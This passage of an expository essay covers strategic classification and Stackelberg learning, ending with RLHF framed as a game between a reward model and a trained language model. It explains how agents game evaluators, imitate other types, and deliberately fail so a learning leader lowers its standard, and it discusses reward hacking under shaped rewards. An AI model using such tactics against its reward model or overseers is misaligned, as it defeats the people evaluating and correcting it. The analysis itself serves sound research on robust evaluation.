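Their simulations support this. They asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviours. The guessed costs correlated with the measured costs at only 0.30. For income, a rule based on the guesses still achieved about 80% of the predicted gain from using measured costs, but for intelligence it achieved none. Dropping the easier half of the behaviours and fitting an ordinary rule to the rest achieved 96% of the gain for income but did slightly worse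 than the naive rule for intelligence.

### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers chose traits partly because the naive and gaming-aware rules for them differed enough to compare. They acknowledge that this favours traits whose naive rules are easy to game, so the advantage of gaming-aware rules may be smaller for a typical trait.

Some of the people the researchers scored had also helped them measure the costs of gaming, which could have made the gaming-aware rule look better than it was. When the researchers excluded anyone they had previously paid for a behaviour in the rule, the gaming-aware rule was still about 12% more accurate than the other rule after disclosure. But in that group, neither rule was less accurate when disclosed than when hidden. The group's estimates for hidden rules are noisy, so this doesn't show that disclosure is harmless, but it weakens the evidence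 that disclosure reduces accuracy.

Phone use also predicted the traits poorly, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income or in intelligence. For intelligence, the researchers wanted to pay $10 to people who scored above the median on a reasoning test and nothing to everyone else. Even on ungamed data, the naive rule's expected error was $4.97, only $0.03 less than the error from paying everyone $5, which would have left nothing to game. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that a gaming-aware rule limits the damage from gaming than that it can still identify the right people.

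It also doesn't test whether deliberately underusing data helps, because it compares the gaming-aware rule with a naive rule and not with a fixed point. In a simulation using the estimated costs, an evaluator who kept refitting the naive rule came close to the gaming-aware rule's accuracy after about four rounds and then got worse. For intelligence, the evaluator eventually did worse than if they had never refitted the rule.

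The stakes were at most about $10 a week, and each challenge lasted less than a week. Someone trying to get a large loan or a job would have more reason to game the rules and more time to learn how. The rules were also linear and used at most three behaviours. Real credit models can use hundreds of features and may reward behaviour in ways that people can't work out from a formula. This could make them harder to game, or leave weaknesses that only determined people find.

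### When hiding the rule works

Over these short periods, the hidden naive rule was more accurate than the disclosed gaming-aware rule, with an error of $3.78 compared with $4.13.

People still reacted to hidden rules, but they often guessed wrong. Across all the challenges, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what the hidden rule rewarded. When participants could see the rule, 75% went in the rewarded direction. In the income challenge, people who couldn't see the rule tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, which lowered their payments, although these average changes could be due to chance.

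The researchers also kept the hidden rules secret by never giving participants a hidden rule for a trait once they had seen a rule for that trait. Outside an experiment, rules leak, as Hardt and colleagues warned, and an agent that sees its rewards can infer a good deal about the rule from them. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who studied a lender's decisions for several months using 30 SIM cards. He learned enough of the algorithm to take $30,000 in one day, then disappeared. A hidden rule can seem to work until someone works it out, and the evaluator may have no warning.

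Uncertainty by itself may not discourage gaming either. Suppose an agent thinks an extra call is equally likely to earn 0 or 2 cents. If it cares only about its average payment, it will make as many extra calls as it would if each one earned exactly 1 cent. A risk-averse agent would make fewer, so an evaluator could reduce gaming by keeping such agents unsure. But then people wouldn't know how the evaluator was judging them, which the law may not allow. European data protection law, for instance, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

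### What a hidden rule cannot do

An evaluator that hides its rule gives up the leader's main advantage, which is that agents respond to the rule it chooses. Agents who can't see the rule respond to the one they expect, so making the actual rule flatter doesn't reduce gaming.

In the simplest case of Frankel and Kartik's model, if the rule is secret and agents expect it to have a sensitivity of e, the evaluator can choose only how to use the data they produce. Its best choice leaves a loss of e²/(1 + e²). If agents expect 0.4, the loss is 0.14, about half the 0.289 under the committed rule. If they expect 1, it is 0.50. Secrecy beats a public commitment only if agents expect a sensitivity below about 0.64. Agents who correctly work out what a secretive evaluator will do expect 0.68, the fixed point, which gives a loss of 0.318.

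The Kenya result resembles the favourable case, in which agents don't know enough to game effectively. As they learn more, secrecy becomes less valuable, and the evaluator can gradually replace it with restraint only if agents can observe that restraint.

Secrecy can also create errors, because people may guess differently about the rule. Suppose every agent has a gaming ability of exactly 1. Under an announced rule, everyone would inflate their data equally and the evaluator could correct for it. If the rule is hidden, half the agents might expect a sensitivity of 0 and not inflate their data, while the other half expect 1 and inflate theirs by a point. The evaluator can't tell who inflated, and even the best linear use of the data leaves a loss of 0.20. Different beliefs have the same effect here as different gaming abilities.

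In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study agents who have to learn a hidden classifier and then try to game it. They define the price of opacity as the evaluator's error when the classifier is hidden minus the error when it is public, and give a sufficient condition for this price to be positive. They also examine how Hardt and colleagues' classifier, which was designed for agents who can see it, performs when it is hidden.

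That assumption matters for the exam with a pass mark of 0.7, because its accuracy depends on qualified candidates gaming their way up to the mark. Suppose the evaluator hides the mark and all the candidates guess 0.69. Those who game the exam raise their scores only to 0.69, so everyone with an honest score between 0.5 and 0.7 fails, and the exam misjudges 20% of candidates. If they guess 0.71 instead, it misjudges only 1%.

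Evaluators often combine secrecy with frequent refitting, so that whatever agents learn soon goes out of date. This can fail badly. Björkegren and colleagues construct an example with three behaviours in which refitting keeps swinging between different weights without settling. Every refitted rule they report has an average squared error below 2 on the data used to fit it and above 1,000 once agents respond. The gaming-aware rule's error is about 7 in both cases. An evaluator who checked each new rule only against the latest data would wrongly conclude each time that the rule worked.

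*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a related case in which an evaluator updates its rule as agents arrive. The agents can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. The paper shows that hiding the rule can multiply the evaluator's mistakes by 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight that agents give to each past rule relative to the one after it. With δ = 0.9, that is a factor of ten. In other cases, the factor depends on how many different profiles agents can disguise as the same one. These are worst-case results, so secrecy may do much less harm in practice, but agents' outdated beliefs can hurt the evaluator as well as the agents.

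### Telling people part of the rule

An evaluator can publish only part of the information about its rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues consider agents who share a belief about which classifiers the evaluator might be using. The evaluator can truthfully rule out some of those classifiers. They show that this can improve accuracy even though it makes agents better at gaming, partly because the extra information can also help qualified agents be accepted.

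Suppose the exam's pass mark is 0.6 and the evaluator can't change it. If candidates know the mark, unqualified candidates scoring between 0.4 and 0.5 game the exam and pass, so the evaluator misjudges 10% of candidates. If they know only that the mark is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, unqualified candidates don't find it worth reaching 0.6. But qualified candidates just above 0.5 don't find it worth raising their scores either, so they fail, and the evaluator misjudges about 3% of candidates.

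Now suppose the evaluator says that the mark is either 0.6 or 0.7, and candidates think the two equally likely. A candidate at 0.45 would have to spend 0.75 to reach 0.6 and have a 50% chance of passing, or 1.25 to reach 0.7 and pass for certain, and neither is worthwhile. A candidate at 0.55 can reach 0.6 by spending only 0.25, which is worthwhile for a 50% chance. Every qualified candidate ends up with at least 0.6 and no unqualified one does, so the exam classifies everyone correctly.

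This only works while candidates believe that the mark might really be 0.7. If the evaluator uses 0.6 every year, candidates will notice, and the exam will again misjudge 10%. In the general version of Cohen and colleagues' model, even computing an agent's best response is intractable, which makes it hard for an evaluator to predict the effect of a given hint.

A more durable approach is to publish the procedure and hide only its outcome. For example, the evaluator could announce that it will draw the pass mark at random from between 0.4 and 0.6 after the exam. Each candidate's chance of passing is then the same as under the graded rule, so nobody gains by gaming. Because candidates know the odds in advance, the evaluator keeps the leader's advantage. But as with the graded rule, it will be tempted to break its word once it has seen the honest scores.

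## What if the evaluator must learn how the agent responds?

The evaluator can tell that a pass mark of 0.7 suits the exam only because they know that raising a score by d costs a candidate 5d. Real evaluators rarely know such costs. To estimate them, Björkegren and colleagues had to spend weeks paying people in Nairobi to change their behaviour. An evaluator who can't run such an experiment has to guess the costs, or put a rule into use and learn from how people respond.

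### Retraining until the rule settles

The simplest approach, which needs no knowledge of costs, is for the evaluator to keep refitting its rule to the latest data, much as AI developers can retrain a reward model on fresh judgements. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) show when this process settles at a stable rule, or fixed point, and how far that rule can be from the optimal one.

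A bank that predicts defaults shows the difference. Suppose that 70% of risky applicants and 30% of safe ones would default if predictions had no effect. But the bank charges more interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. Each percentage point of predicted risk above 50% raises the true default rate by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount.

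If the bank predicts 70% for risky applicants, 74% of them default. It retrains and predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. The process settles at 75%, where the prediction matches the outcome. But the bank's average squared error would be about 2% lower if it predicted 83% for risky applicants and 17% for safe ones. These exaggerated predictions would make outcomes easier to predict, but they would also raise the default rate among risky applicants from 75% to about 77%.

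The optimal rule here is more extreme than the stable one, whereas in Frankel and Kartik's model it is flatter. So an evaluator who knows only that people react to its rule can't tell whether to make the stable rule more extreme or flatter.

Retraining may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues' condition uses three quantities:

- ε is how far the data can shift when the rule changes by one unit.
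- γ is how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum.
- β is how quickly the slope of the error can change as the rule or the data change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds bring the rule about a thousand times closer. If it is 1 or more, retraining can fail. In one example, an evaluator predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 0.5 and 1 if it is lower. Retraining makes the evaluator alternate between predicting 1 and 0 forever, and each prediction is as wrong as possible. No stable rule exists, but predicting 0.5 is optimal.

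Frankel and Kartik's model can behave similarly. In the simplest case, retraining from the naive rule gives sensitivities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.61 before settling at 0.68. But when k, their measure of exposure to gaming, is 3, the sensitivity ends up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13. The losses at those two values are 5.2 and 0.76, compared with 0.60 at the fixed point that retraining never reaches. Ignoring the data would give a loss of 1.

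Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining on 18,357 credit records, with borrowers who could change three features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers responded weakly but did not settle when they responded strongly. A gradual version, which adjusted the rule slightly each round, also settled when responses were weak, even though none of the tested cases met the condition that the paper proves is enough to guarantee this.

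If the data respond weakly enough to the rule and the error curves sharply enough, every stable rule is close to every optimal one. Otherwise, stable and optimal rules can be far apart, a point *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses. The paper identifies conditions under which every local minimum of the error, with people's reactions included, is also a global minimum. Under those conditions, an evaluator can search for the optimal rule directly.

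### Learning by trying rules

To search for the best committed rule, an evaluator has to try different rules and see how agents respond to each. Researchers measure its progress by Stackelberg regret:

Stackelberg regret = total loss of the rules used − total loss of the best single rule, with agents responding to that rule

If this regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the evaluator's average loss approaches that of the best committed rule. External regret, a more common measure in machine learning, also compares the evaluator with the best single rule, but holds the agents' past behaviour fixed.

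Chen, Liu and Podimata, in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, show that these two goals can conflict. In their example, an evaluator chooses between two rules, here called A and B, with these error rates:

| Rule applied | Agents responding to A | Agents responding to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 90% |
| B | 5% | 25% |

An evaluator who always uses A makes about 200 mistakes in 1,000 rounds, which is the best either rule can do once agents respond to it. But on the same data, B would have made only 50, so external regret is 150 and a standard learning method will move towards B. Agents then respond to B, and the evaluator makes 250 mistakes. External regret is now zero, because A would do much worse on the new data. B is therefore the fixed-point rule, even though A is the best commitment.

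Chen and colleagues design a method for low Stackelberg regret instead. It assumes that agents can change their messages by at most a distance δ. The agent's original message is therefore within δ of the one the evaluator sees, so anything the agent would have submitted under another rule is within 2δ of it. When another rule would give the same verdict on everything in that range, the evaluator knows how that rule would have done without trying it. They prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

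An evaluator can learn with even less information. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) analyses a method that changes the rule slightly in a random direction, waits for agents to adapt, and uses the resulting loss to decide how to change the rule next. If the loss after agents adapt has a simple bowl shape, total regret grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), where T is the number of rules tried. The bound on average regret then shrinks as 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many trials.

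Other limits come from how little each response reveals. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) considers a defender who decides how often to guard each of several targets and an attacker who then picks one. With 100 targets, specifying each frequency to within 0.001 takes about 10 bits, or 1,000 bits in all. Each attack reveals only which of the 100 targets the attacker picked, which is less than 7 bits. No method can therefore guarantee finding the best defence to that precision in fewer than about 150 attacks. The number of attacks the paper's method needs grows almost in proportion to the number of targets, while earlier methods needed up to the cube of the number of targets.

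Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2026), in *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, discuss leaders who see some context before each round, such as reports of suspicious activity in a wildlife park, and then face a follower of unknown type. If an adversary chooses both the contexts and the types, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so no amount of experience is enough for the leader to learn to play well. Learning becomes possible if either sequence comes from a fixed distribution, or if the rule linking context to type belongs to a suitably limited set. The leader doesn't always need to identify the type, because one strategy may work well against several types.

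Learning is harder when agents differ, even if the evaluator knows what it costs them to change their features. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) studies how many ungamed examples an evaluator needs to find a good linear rule. If a given change costs everyone the same, that number grows with the number of features, as in ordinary learning. If the cost depends on where a person starts, the paper's measure of learning difficulty can be infinite with only two features, in which case no finite number of examples is guaranteed to be enough.

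### When a small error about costs ruins the rule

An evaluator can't always experiment. A school, for example, can't try a series of admission rules on the same applicants. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) study an evaluator who must choose one rule using estimated costs. They prove that, however small the error in the estimate, there is a population for which the rule is perfect under the estimated cost and no better than a coin toss under the true one.

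A variation on the exam shows how this can happen. Suppose half the candidates have an honest score of 0.5 and are qualified, while the other half have 0.499 and aren't. If raising a score by d costs 5d and passing is worth 1, a pass mark of 0.6995 judges everyone correctly, because reaching it would cost qualified candidates 0.9975 and the others 1.0025. But the exam misjudges half the candidates if the evaluator's estimate of the cost is slightly off, since everyone passes if the true cost is 1% lower than the estimate and nobody does if it is 1% higher.

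Assuming that gaming is slightly easier than it seems doesn't solve the problem. An evaluator who plans for a cost of 4.95d will set a mark of about 0.7015, and if the true cost is 5d, no qualified candidate can reach it. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld make the general point that a rule that relies on qualified people changing their features fails if the evaluator overestimates how far they can move or underestimates how far unqualified people can.

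These examples put everyone at the boundary. In the original exam, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, a 1% error about costs would misjudge only about 0.2% of candidates. But Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld find that small errors can also be very harmful in more ordinary populations, where the features of qualified and unqualified people each follow a bell curve. The danger is greatest for features with a low cost of change. If the evaluator estimates that a unit of change costs 0.02 when it actually costs 0.01, the estimate is off by only 0.01, but an agent willing to bear a total cost of 1 can move 100 units instead of 50. With many features, such errors can push the rule's accuracy towards that of a coin toss.

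Their remedy is a minimax rule. The evaluator lists all the costs it considers plausible, finds each rule's highest loss under any of them, and picks the rule for which this is lowest. To make the search manageable, they add a penalty proportional to the largest change in score that an agent's costs allow.

Suppose the evaluator of the original exam knows only that the cost per unit is between 4 and 10, and that everyone can game. A mark of 0.7 is right for a cost of 5, but with it the evaluator misjudges 10% of candidates if the cost is 10. With a mark of 0.675, the evaluator misjudges at most 7.5% of candidates at any cost in that range, but 2.5% if the cost is 5.

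A lottery would do better in this case. If the chance of passing rises evenly from 0 at a score of 0.375 to 1 at 0.625, no one gains by gaming at any cost in the range, and the exam always misjudges 6.25% of test takers. The evaluator needs to know only the lowest plausible cost of gaming. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld consider only rules without lotteries, which is why caution can fail in their setting.

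Neither remedy helps in the exam where all the scores are 0.5 or 0.499. If the cost might be 1% higher or lower than 5, every fixed pass mark risks misjudging half the candidates, and a lottery gives both groups almost the same chance of passing. The minimax guarantee also doesn't cover costs outside the evaluator's list, and a longer list means the rule must compromise more.

Real errors may do less damage than the worst case. Björkegren and colleagues' simulations with guessed costs suggest this for income, but not for intelligence.

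### The slower side leads

An evaluator leads in a Stackelberg game because its rule stays in place long enough for agents to adapt to it. Zrnic and colleagues note that a fast evaluator can reverse these roles. Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every few hours, while spammers change their messages once a week. A spammer who designs messages to beat today's filter will face a different one by tomorrow. The spammer does better to choose messages that will get through after the filter has reacted to them, which makes the spammer the leader.

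Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-hailing drivers who exploited a fast-reacting algorithm by logging off together, waiting for the apparent shortage to push up fares, and then logging back on.

In this model, the evaluator and the agents both learn over time. If the evaluator changes its rule much more slowly than the agents adapt, and searches for the rule with the lowest loss after they adapt, play approaches the outcome where the evaluator leads. If the evaluator refits its rule much faster than the agents adapt, and the agents learn to anticipate its reaction, play approaches the outcome where the agents lead.

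Both sides can prefer the second outcome. Suppose quality equals a single feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and all agents can freely raise that feature by up to 2. The evaluator estimates quality by multiplying the feature it observes by a sensitivity θ. When the evaluator leads, agents raise the feature by 2 under any positive θ, so the evaluator's best choice is θ = 0.2. Its average squared error is then 0.8, and agents raise their scores by 0.4.

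When the agents lead, they know that the evaluator will respond to inflation of μ by setting θ = 1/(1 + μ²). Their gain is then μ/(1 + μ²), which is highest when μ is 1, so they inflate half as much. The evaluator sets θ = 0.5, its error falls to 0.5, and the agents' gain rises to 0.5. If the agents could raise the feature by no more than 1, they would raise it by 1 whether they led or followed, and the order wouldn't matter.

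This example depends heavily on the evaluator's rule having no constant term. If it had one, the evaluator could subtract the shared inflation and make no errors, whichever side led. Zrnic and colleagues also study a classification model in which only unqualified people can change their features, and prove that neither side does worse when agents lead. In simulations where changing features took effort, both sides did better when agents led, although this advantage disappeared when changes took a lot of effort and most people were qualified. In other games, each side may prefer to lead or to follow.

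When there are many agents, they also have to act together to influence the rule. One spammer among thousands has almost no effect on the next filter, so it gains nothing by holding back. The drivers had to coordinate to change the fare. A single agent that deals with the same evaluator repeatedly can influence the rule by itself.

### Agents who pretend to be a different type

An agent who expects the evaluator to learn from its behaviour may act partly to influence what the evaluator learns. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a ranger who can patrol one of two areas and a poacher who attacks one. The poacher is type A or type B with equal probability, depending on how black-market prices affect its payoffs.

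| Area patrolled | Area attacked | Ranger's payoff | Type A's payoff | Type B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against a known type A, the ranger should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. The poacher then expects 0 from attacking either area, so a tiny adjustment to the patrols is enough to make the poacher choose area 1. The ranger gets 0.5 on average. Against a known type B, the ranger should divide its time equally and gets 0 on average.

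A ranger who learns an attacker's type from past attacks gives type A a reason to behave like type B. The ranger then patrols each area half the time, and type A attacks area 1 for an average payoff of 1 instead of 0. The ranger gets 0 instead of 0.5 and never sees behaviour that would reveal the mistake.

The ranger can prevent this by patrolling area 1 slightly more than half the time whenever the poacher behaves like type B. A real type B then prefers area 2, which lowers the ranger's payoff by about 0.005 on average. But a type A who keeps up the imitation must also attack area 2, where it expects to lose a third of a point, so it stops pretending and reveals its type. Averaged over both types, the ranger's payoff rises from 0 to 0.2475.

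This solution requires the ranger to know which types are possible and the poacher to keep imitating even when doing so hurts the poacher. Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating the leader's best policy is NP-hard in general. The problem becomes manageable if the leader can choose strategies at random and is limited to policies that give every type a reason to be honest.

A follower's deception can sometimes help the leader too. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −2 if both defect and −1 if both cooperate, but a follower would normally defect against a cooperative leader. If the follower convincingly pretends to prefer cooperation, the leader cooperates, the follower has to cooperate too, and both are better off.

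A follower who isn't limited to imitating a few known types can do much more. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a follower can efficiently compute the false preferences that would benefit it most. One of the paper's examples is equivalent to dividing a prize worth 1. The leader proposes a split, and the follower can refuse it and take 0.1 instead. A leader who knows this keeps 0.9. But if the follower acts as if refusing were worth 1, the leader concludes that it can't keep anything, and the follower gets 1 instead of 0.1.

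If the leader sees only the follower's responses, the follower can make any outcome look like the leader's best option, as long as it gives the leader at least as much as the leader could guarantee itself against any opponent. The follower does this by cooperating when the leader plays the strategy the follower wants and otherwise responding in whatever way is worst for the leader.

### Waiting before reacting

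An agent that misleads an evaluator usually gives something up right away. For example, a follower who refuses a good offer loses that offer. Haghtalab and colleagues show that an evaluator can use this by reacting slowly, as long as the agent values immediate rewards more than distant ones.

A discount factor, γ, represents the agent's patience. It is how much a reward of 1 in the next round is worth to the agent now. It can also represent the chance that the agent will still be there in the next round.

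Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent gains 0.2 per round by meeting the evaluator's current standard. If the agent fails once, the evaluator will conclude that the standard is too high and lower it permanently, after which the agent will gain 0.5 per round. By failing on purpose, the agent loses 0.2 now but gains an extra 0.3 per round once the standard drops. If the evaluator lowers the standard in the next round, those extra gains are worth 0.3 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 2.7 now, so the agent fails deliberately. If the evaluator waits 26 rounds, the extra gains are worth only 0.19 now, which is less than the 0.2 lost, so the agent does better to meet the standard.

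The general argument is just as short. If the evaluator waits D rounds before using what it sees, the agent's behaviour now can't affect its rewards any sooner than that. With rewards between 0 and 1 per round, everything from then on is worth at most

γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + γᴰ⁺² + … = γᴰ/(1 − γ)

The agent will never sacrifice more than this to mislead the evaluator, so its behaviour is close to a best response to the current rule. The evaluator can therefore learn from it with a method that tolerates small errors. Haghtalab and colleagues' formula gives the following delays to keep the sacrifice to at most 0.05.

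| Discount factor γ | Horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Delay in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 53 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 761 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,904 |

A more patient agent requires a much longer delay. If an agent values all future rewards equally and expects to stay forever, no finite delay is enough.

Waiting slows learning. Suppose a seller knows that the most a regular buyer will pay is between 0 and 1, and wants to find that amount to within 0.01. If the buyer buys whenever the price is below that amount, the seller can halve the range with each offer and needs only 7 offers. Against a patient buyer, Haghtalab and colleagues' method leaves a margin for small lies and cuts the range by only a quarter each time, so it needs 17 offers. With γ at 0.9, it also waits between 37 and 80 rounds between offers, so the search takes nearly 1,000 rounds.

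During the waiting rounds, the seller charges a price just below the current range, which the buyer accepts. The revenue the seller gives up this way shrinks as the range narrows, so the total revenue lost to the buyer's patience is roughly fixed, however long the game lasts. Strategic classification is harder because the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given average loss rises in proportion to the agent's horizon. A horizon of 100 requires about 100 times as many rounds as a horizon of 1.

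The evaluator may not know γ, which measures how patient the agent is. For the pricing and security problems, Haghtalab and colleagues run several searches at once with different delays and combine the results that are consistent with one another. This works, but regret is somewhat higher than when γ is known.

Delay is itself a commitment, because the evaluator must ignore useful evidence until the delay ends. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine a third party that withholds the agent's responses so that the evaluator can't act on them early. Without one, an evaluator who discovers a new way of gaming its rule will want to fix the rule immediately. If the agent's discount factor is 0.99, the evaluator would have to leave the flaw open for the full 761-round delay. An agent who doubts that the evaluator will wait has a reason to mislead it again.

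## In training from human feedback, who moves first?

In RLHF, the reward model is the evaluator and the model being trained is the agent. If a developer trains the reward model, freezes it and then trains the agent against it, the developer has committed to a feedback rule, so the evaluator moves first.

This commitment can be bad because the reward model is usually a naive rule, which developers fit to judgements of outputs produced before the agent had any reason to game it.

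If the developer keeps retraining the reward model on judgements of the agent's latest outputs, as in the 2017 loop, the reward model becomes the follower. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the result co-adaptation. Each repair to the evaluator changes the conditions the agent trains under, so the pressure to game the evaluator may move elsewhere or become harder to see.

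A reward model learned alongside one agent may be a poor rule to commit to later. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier findings that such models can fail when researchers use them to train a new agent from scratch. New agents trained on the paper's own repaired rewards did better, coming close to the best possible performance in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. In glucose monitoring, however, performance worsened when the new agent trained for much longer than the original had.

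To lead, a side must also anticipate how the other will respond, and standard training teaches neither side to do this. The agent's learning algorithm treats the current reward model as permanent, and retraining the reward model treats the agent's latest outputs as given, so at best the two settle at a fixed point where neither has a leader's advantage. Zrnic and colleagues showed that relative learning speed can change this, but it does so only if one side learns to anticipate the other.

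### Opposite roles in published work

Researchers who model RLHF as a Stackelberg game disagree about which player moves first. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes two methods, STA-RLHF and SPAC, that make the language model the leader and the reward model the follower. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, use the same order and call it natural because the reward model trains on what the language model produces. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, make the reward the leader and the agent the follower, as do Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*.

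The choice of who moves first determines what researchers try to fix. If the evaluator leads, they redesign the reward and leave the agent's learning algorithm alone. If the agent leads, they change how the agent learns and let the reward model keep fitting the latest data. They can infer little about one arrangement from a result about the other, because in each they assume that the follower doesn't plan ahead.

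*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses "leader" in another sense. Both players are language models. The leader answers a question, and the follower sees that answer and tries to write one that people would like better. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, while 35% rank them B, C, A and 25% rank them C, A, B. For each answer, a majority prefers one of the others. The leader should choose A, because 40% of people still prefer it to the follower's best reply, compared with 35% for B and 25% for C. The leader commits to an answer and people's preferences stay fixed, so nobody commits to a feedback rule.

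### When the evaluator leads

Chakraborty and colleagues say they are the first to formulate RLHF as a two-level problem. At the upper level the evaluator chooses a reward, and at the lower level the agent maximises it. The usual loop fits the reward to the clips the agent has just produced and ignores that a different reward would have led to different clips. Their method accounts for this, so in the terms of performative prediction it looks for the optimal rule instead of a stable one. On simulated robot tasks, it cut the number of samples needed by up to 63%.

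But for RLHF, their objective measures how well the reward predicts people's choices between clips, not how good the clips are. Suppose a robot can carry a cup, which always works, or throw it, which works half the time. With an accurate reward, the robot always carries the cup, so every pair of clips looks alike and people choose at random, which no reward can predict. With a reward that undervalues carrying, the robot throws the cup. Half the pairs then contain one success and one failure, and the reward easily predicts those choices. Taken literally, the objective favours the reward that makes the robot throw. The general framework allows other objectives, and a suitable prior on the reward could also rule out that reward.

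Wang and colleagues give their evaluator a more direct goal, which is the user's average utility from the agent's answers. They start from a penalty that developers usually add to keep the agent close to the base model, the language model it started from. The agent maximises

average reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's answers have moved from the base model's, and β is the weight of the penalty. The best response has a simple form. The agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to

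(its probability under the base model) × exp(reward/β)

With β = 1, one extra point of reward therefore multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7.

In their example, the base model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral answer 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral answer at 2. If the evaluator uses those values as rewards, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23%, and the user's average utility is 1.23. If the evaluator exaggerates the user's preference by setting the rewards at 0 and 3, the share rises to 69% and the user's average utility to 1.69.

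Wang and colleagues work out how far the exaggeration should go when rewards must lie between 0 and a bound B. They prove that the best reward gives B to every answer worth more to the user than some threshold, and 0 to every answer worth less. The threshold differs from question to question and equals the average utility that the user ends up with. This is because raising one answer's reward makes that answer more common and all the others less common, which helps the user exactly when that answer is better than the current average.

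Suppose the base model gives a poor answer 60% of the time, a decent one 30% and an excellent one 10%. These answers are worth 0, 1 and 2 to the user, and β is 1. If B is 1, the evaluator should give the full reward to both the decent and the excellent answer, for an average utility of 0.81. Rewarding only the excellent answer would give 0.72. If B is 3, the agent moves further from the base model, and the evaluator should reward only the excellent answer, for an average utility of 1.48. Rewarding both would give 1.16.

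Frankel and Kartik's evaluator commits to a flatter rule than the fixed point because agents respond to the rule by gaming it. Wang and colleagues' evaluator commits to an exaggerated rule because its agent responds too little, held near the base model by the penalty. This evaluator cares only about which answers the agent gives, not about having an accurate score, so it has no reason to go back to honest scores afterwards.

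B is the only part of Wang and colleagues' model that accounts for gaming. No answer can become more than exp(B/β) times as common as under the base model, or about 20 times if B is 3 and β is 1. They rely on this limit to prevent reward hacking, and treat B as a setting for the developer to tune.

A variation on the political example shows how much the result depends on that setting. Suppose the base model also gives a worthless answer one time in a thousand, with the left-leaning answer becoming less frequent by the same amount, and the evaluator wrongly values the worthless answer at 2.5. If B is 3, the threshold is 1.70, so the neutral and worthless answers both pass, and the worthless one makes up only 0.7% of the agent's output. If B is 10, the threshold rises to 2.44, the neutral answer fails, and the worthless one makes up 96% of the output. This recommendation follows from the theorem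 because the theorem assumes that the evaluator's estimates are the user's true utility.

Wang and colleagues tested a smooth version of the pass mark because, with a sharp one, a tiny change in an answer's estimated value can flip its reward. They used the shaped reward to steer two language models, each with 8 billion parameters, as the models wrote, without retraining them. The table shows the answers' average score under the original, unshaped reward model when the models were steered with ARGS, a method that scores candidates for the next word or part of a word.

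| Model and source of questions | No steering | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Llama, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Llama, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 |

The scores depended on where the threshold was set. For Qwen on SHP, a set of Reddit-style questions, setting the threshold at the base model's average instead of the theorem's value lowered the score from 3.40 to 3.30. With controlled decoding, another steering method, the same change lowered the score from 3.37 to 3.18.

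GPT-4 also compared answers produced with the shaped and original rewards. Averaged over six comparisons, it rated the shaped-reward answers as better or tied 67% of the time. Because ties count, two equally good methods would also score above 50%.

These tests support the claim that an evaluator can gain by exaggerating to a follower whose response it can calculate. They don't show how an agent would respond if it trained for a long time on the shaped reward and could search for answers that the reward model overrates. Wang and colleagues leave training to future work.

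### When the agent leads

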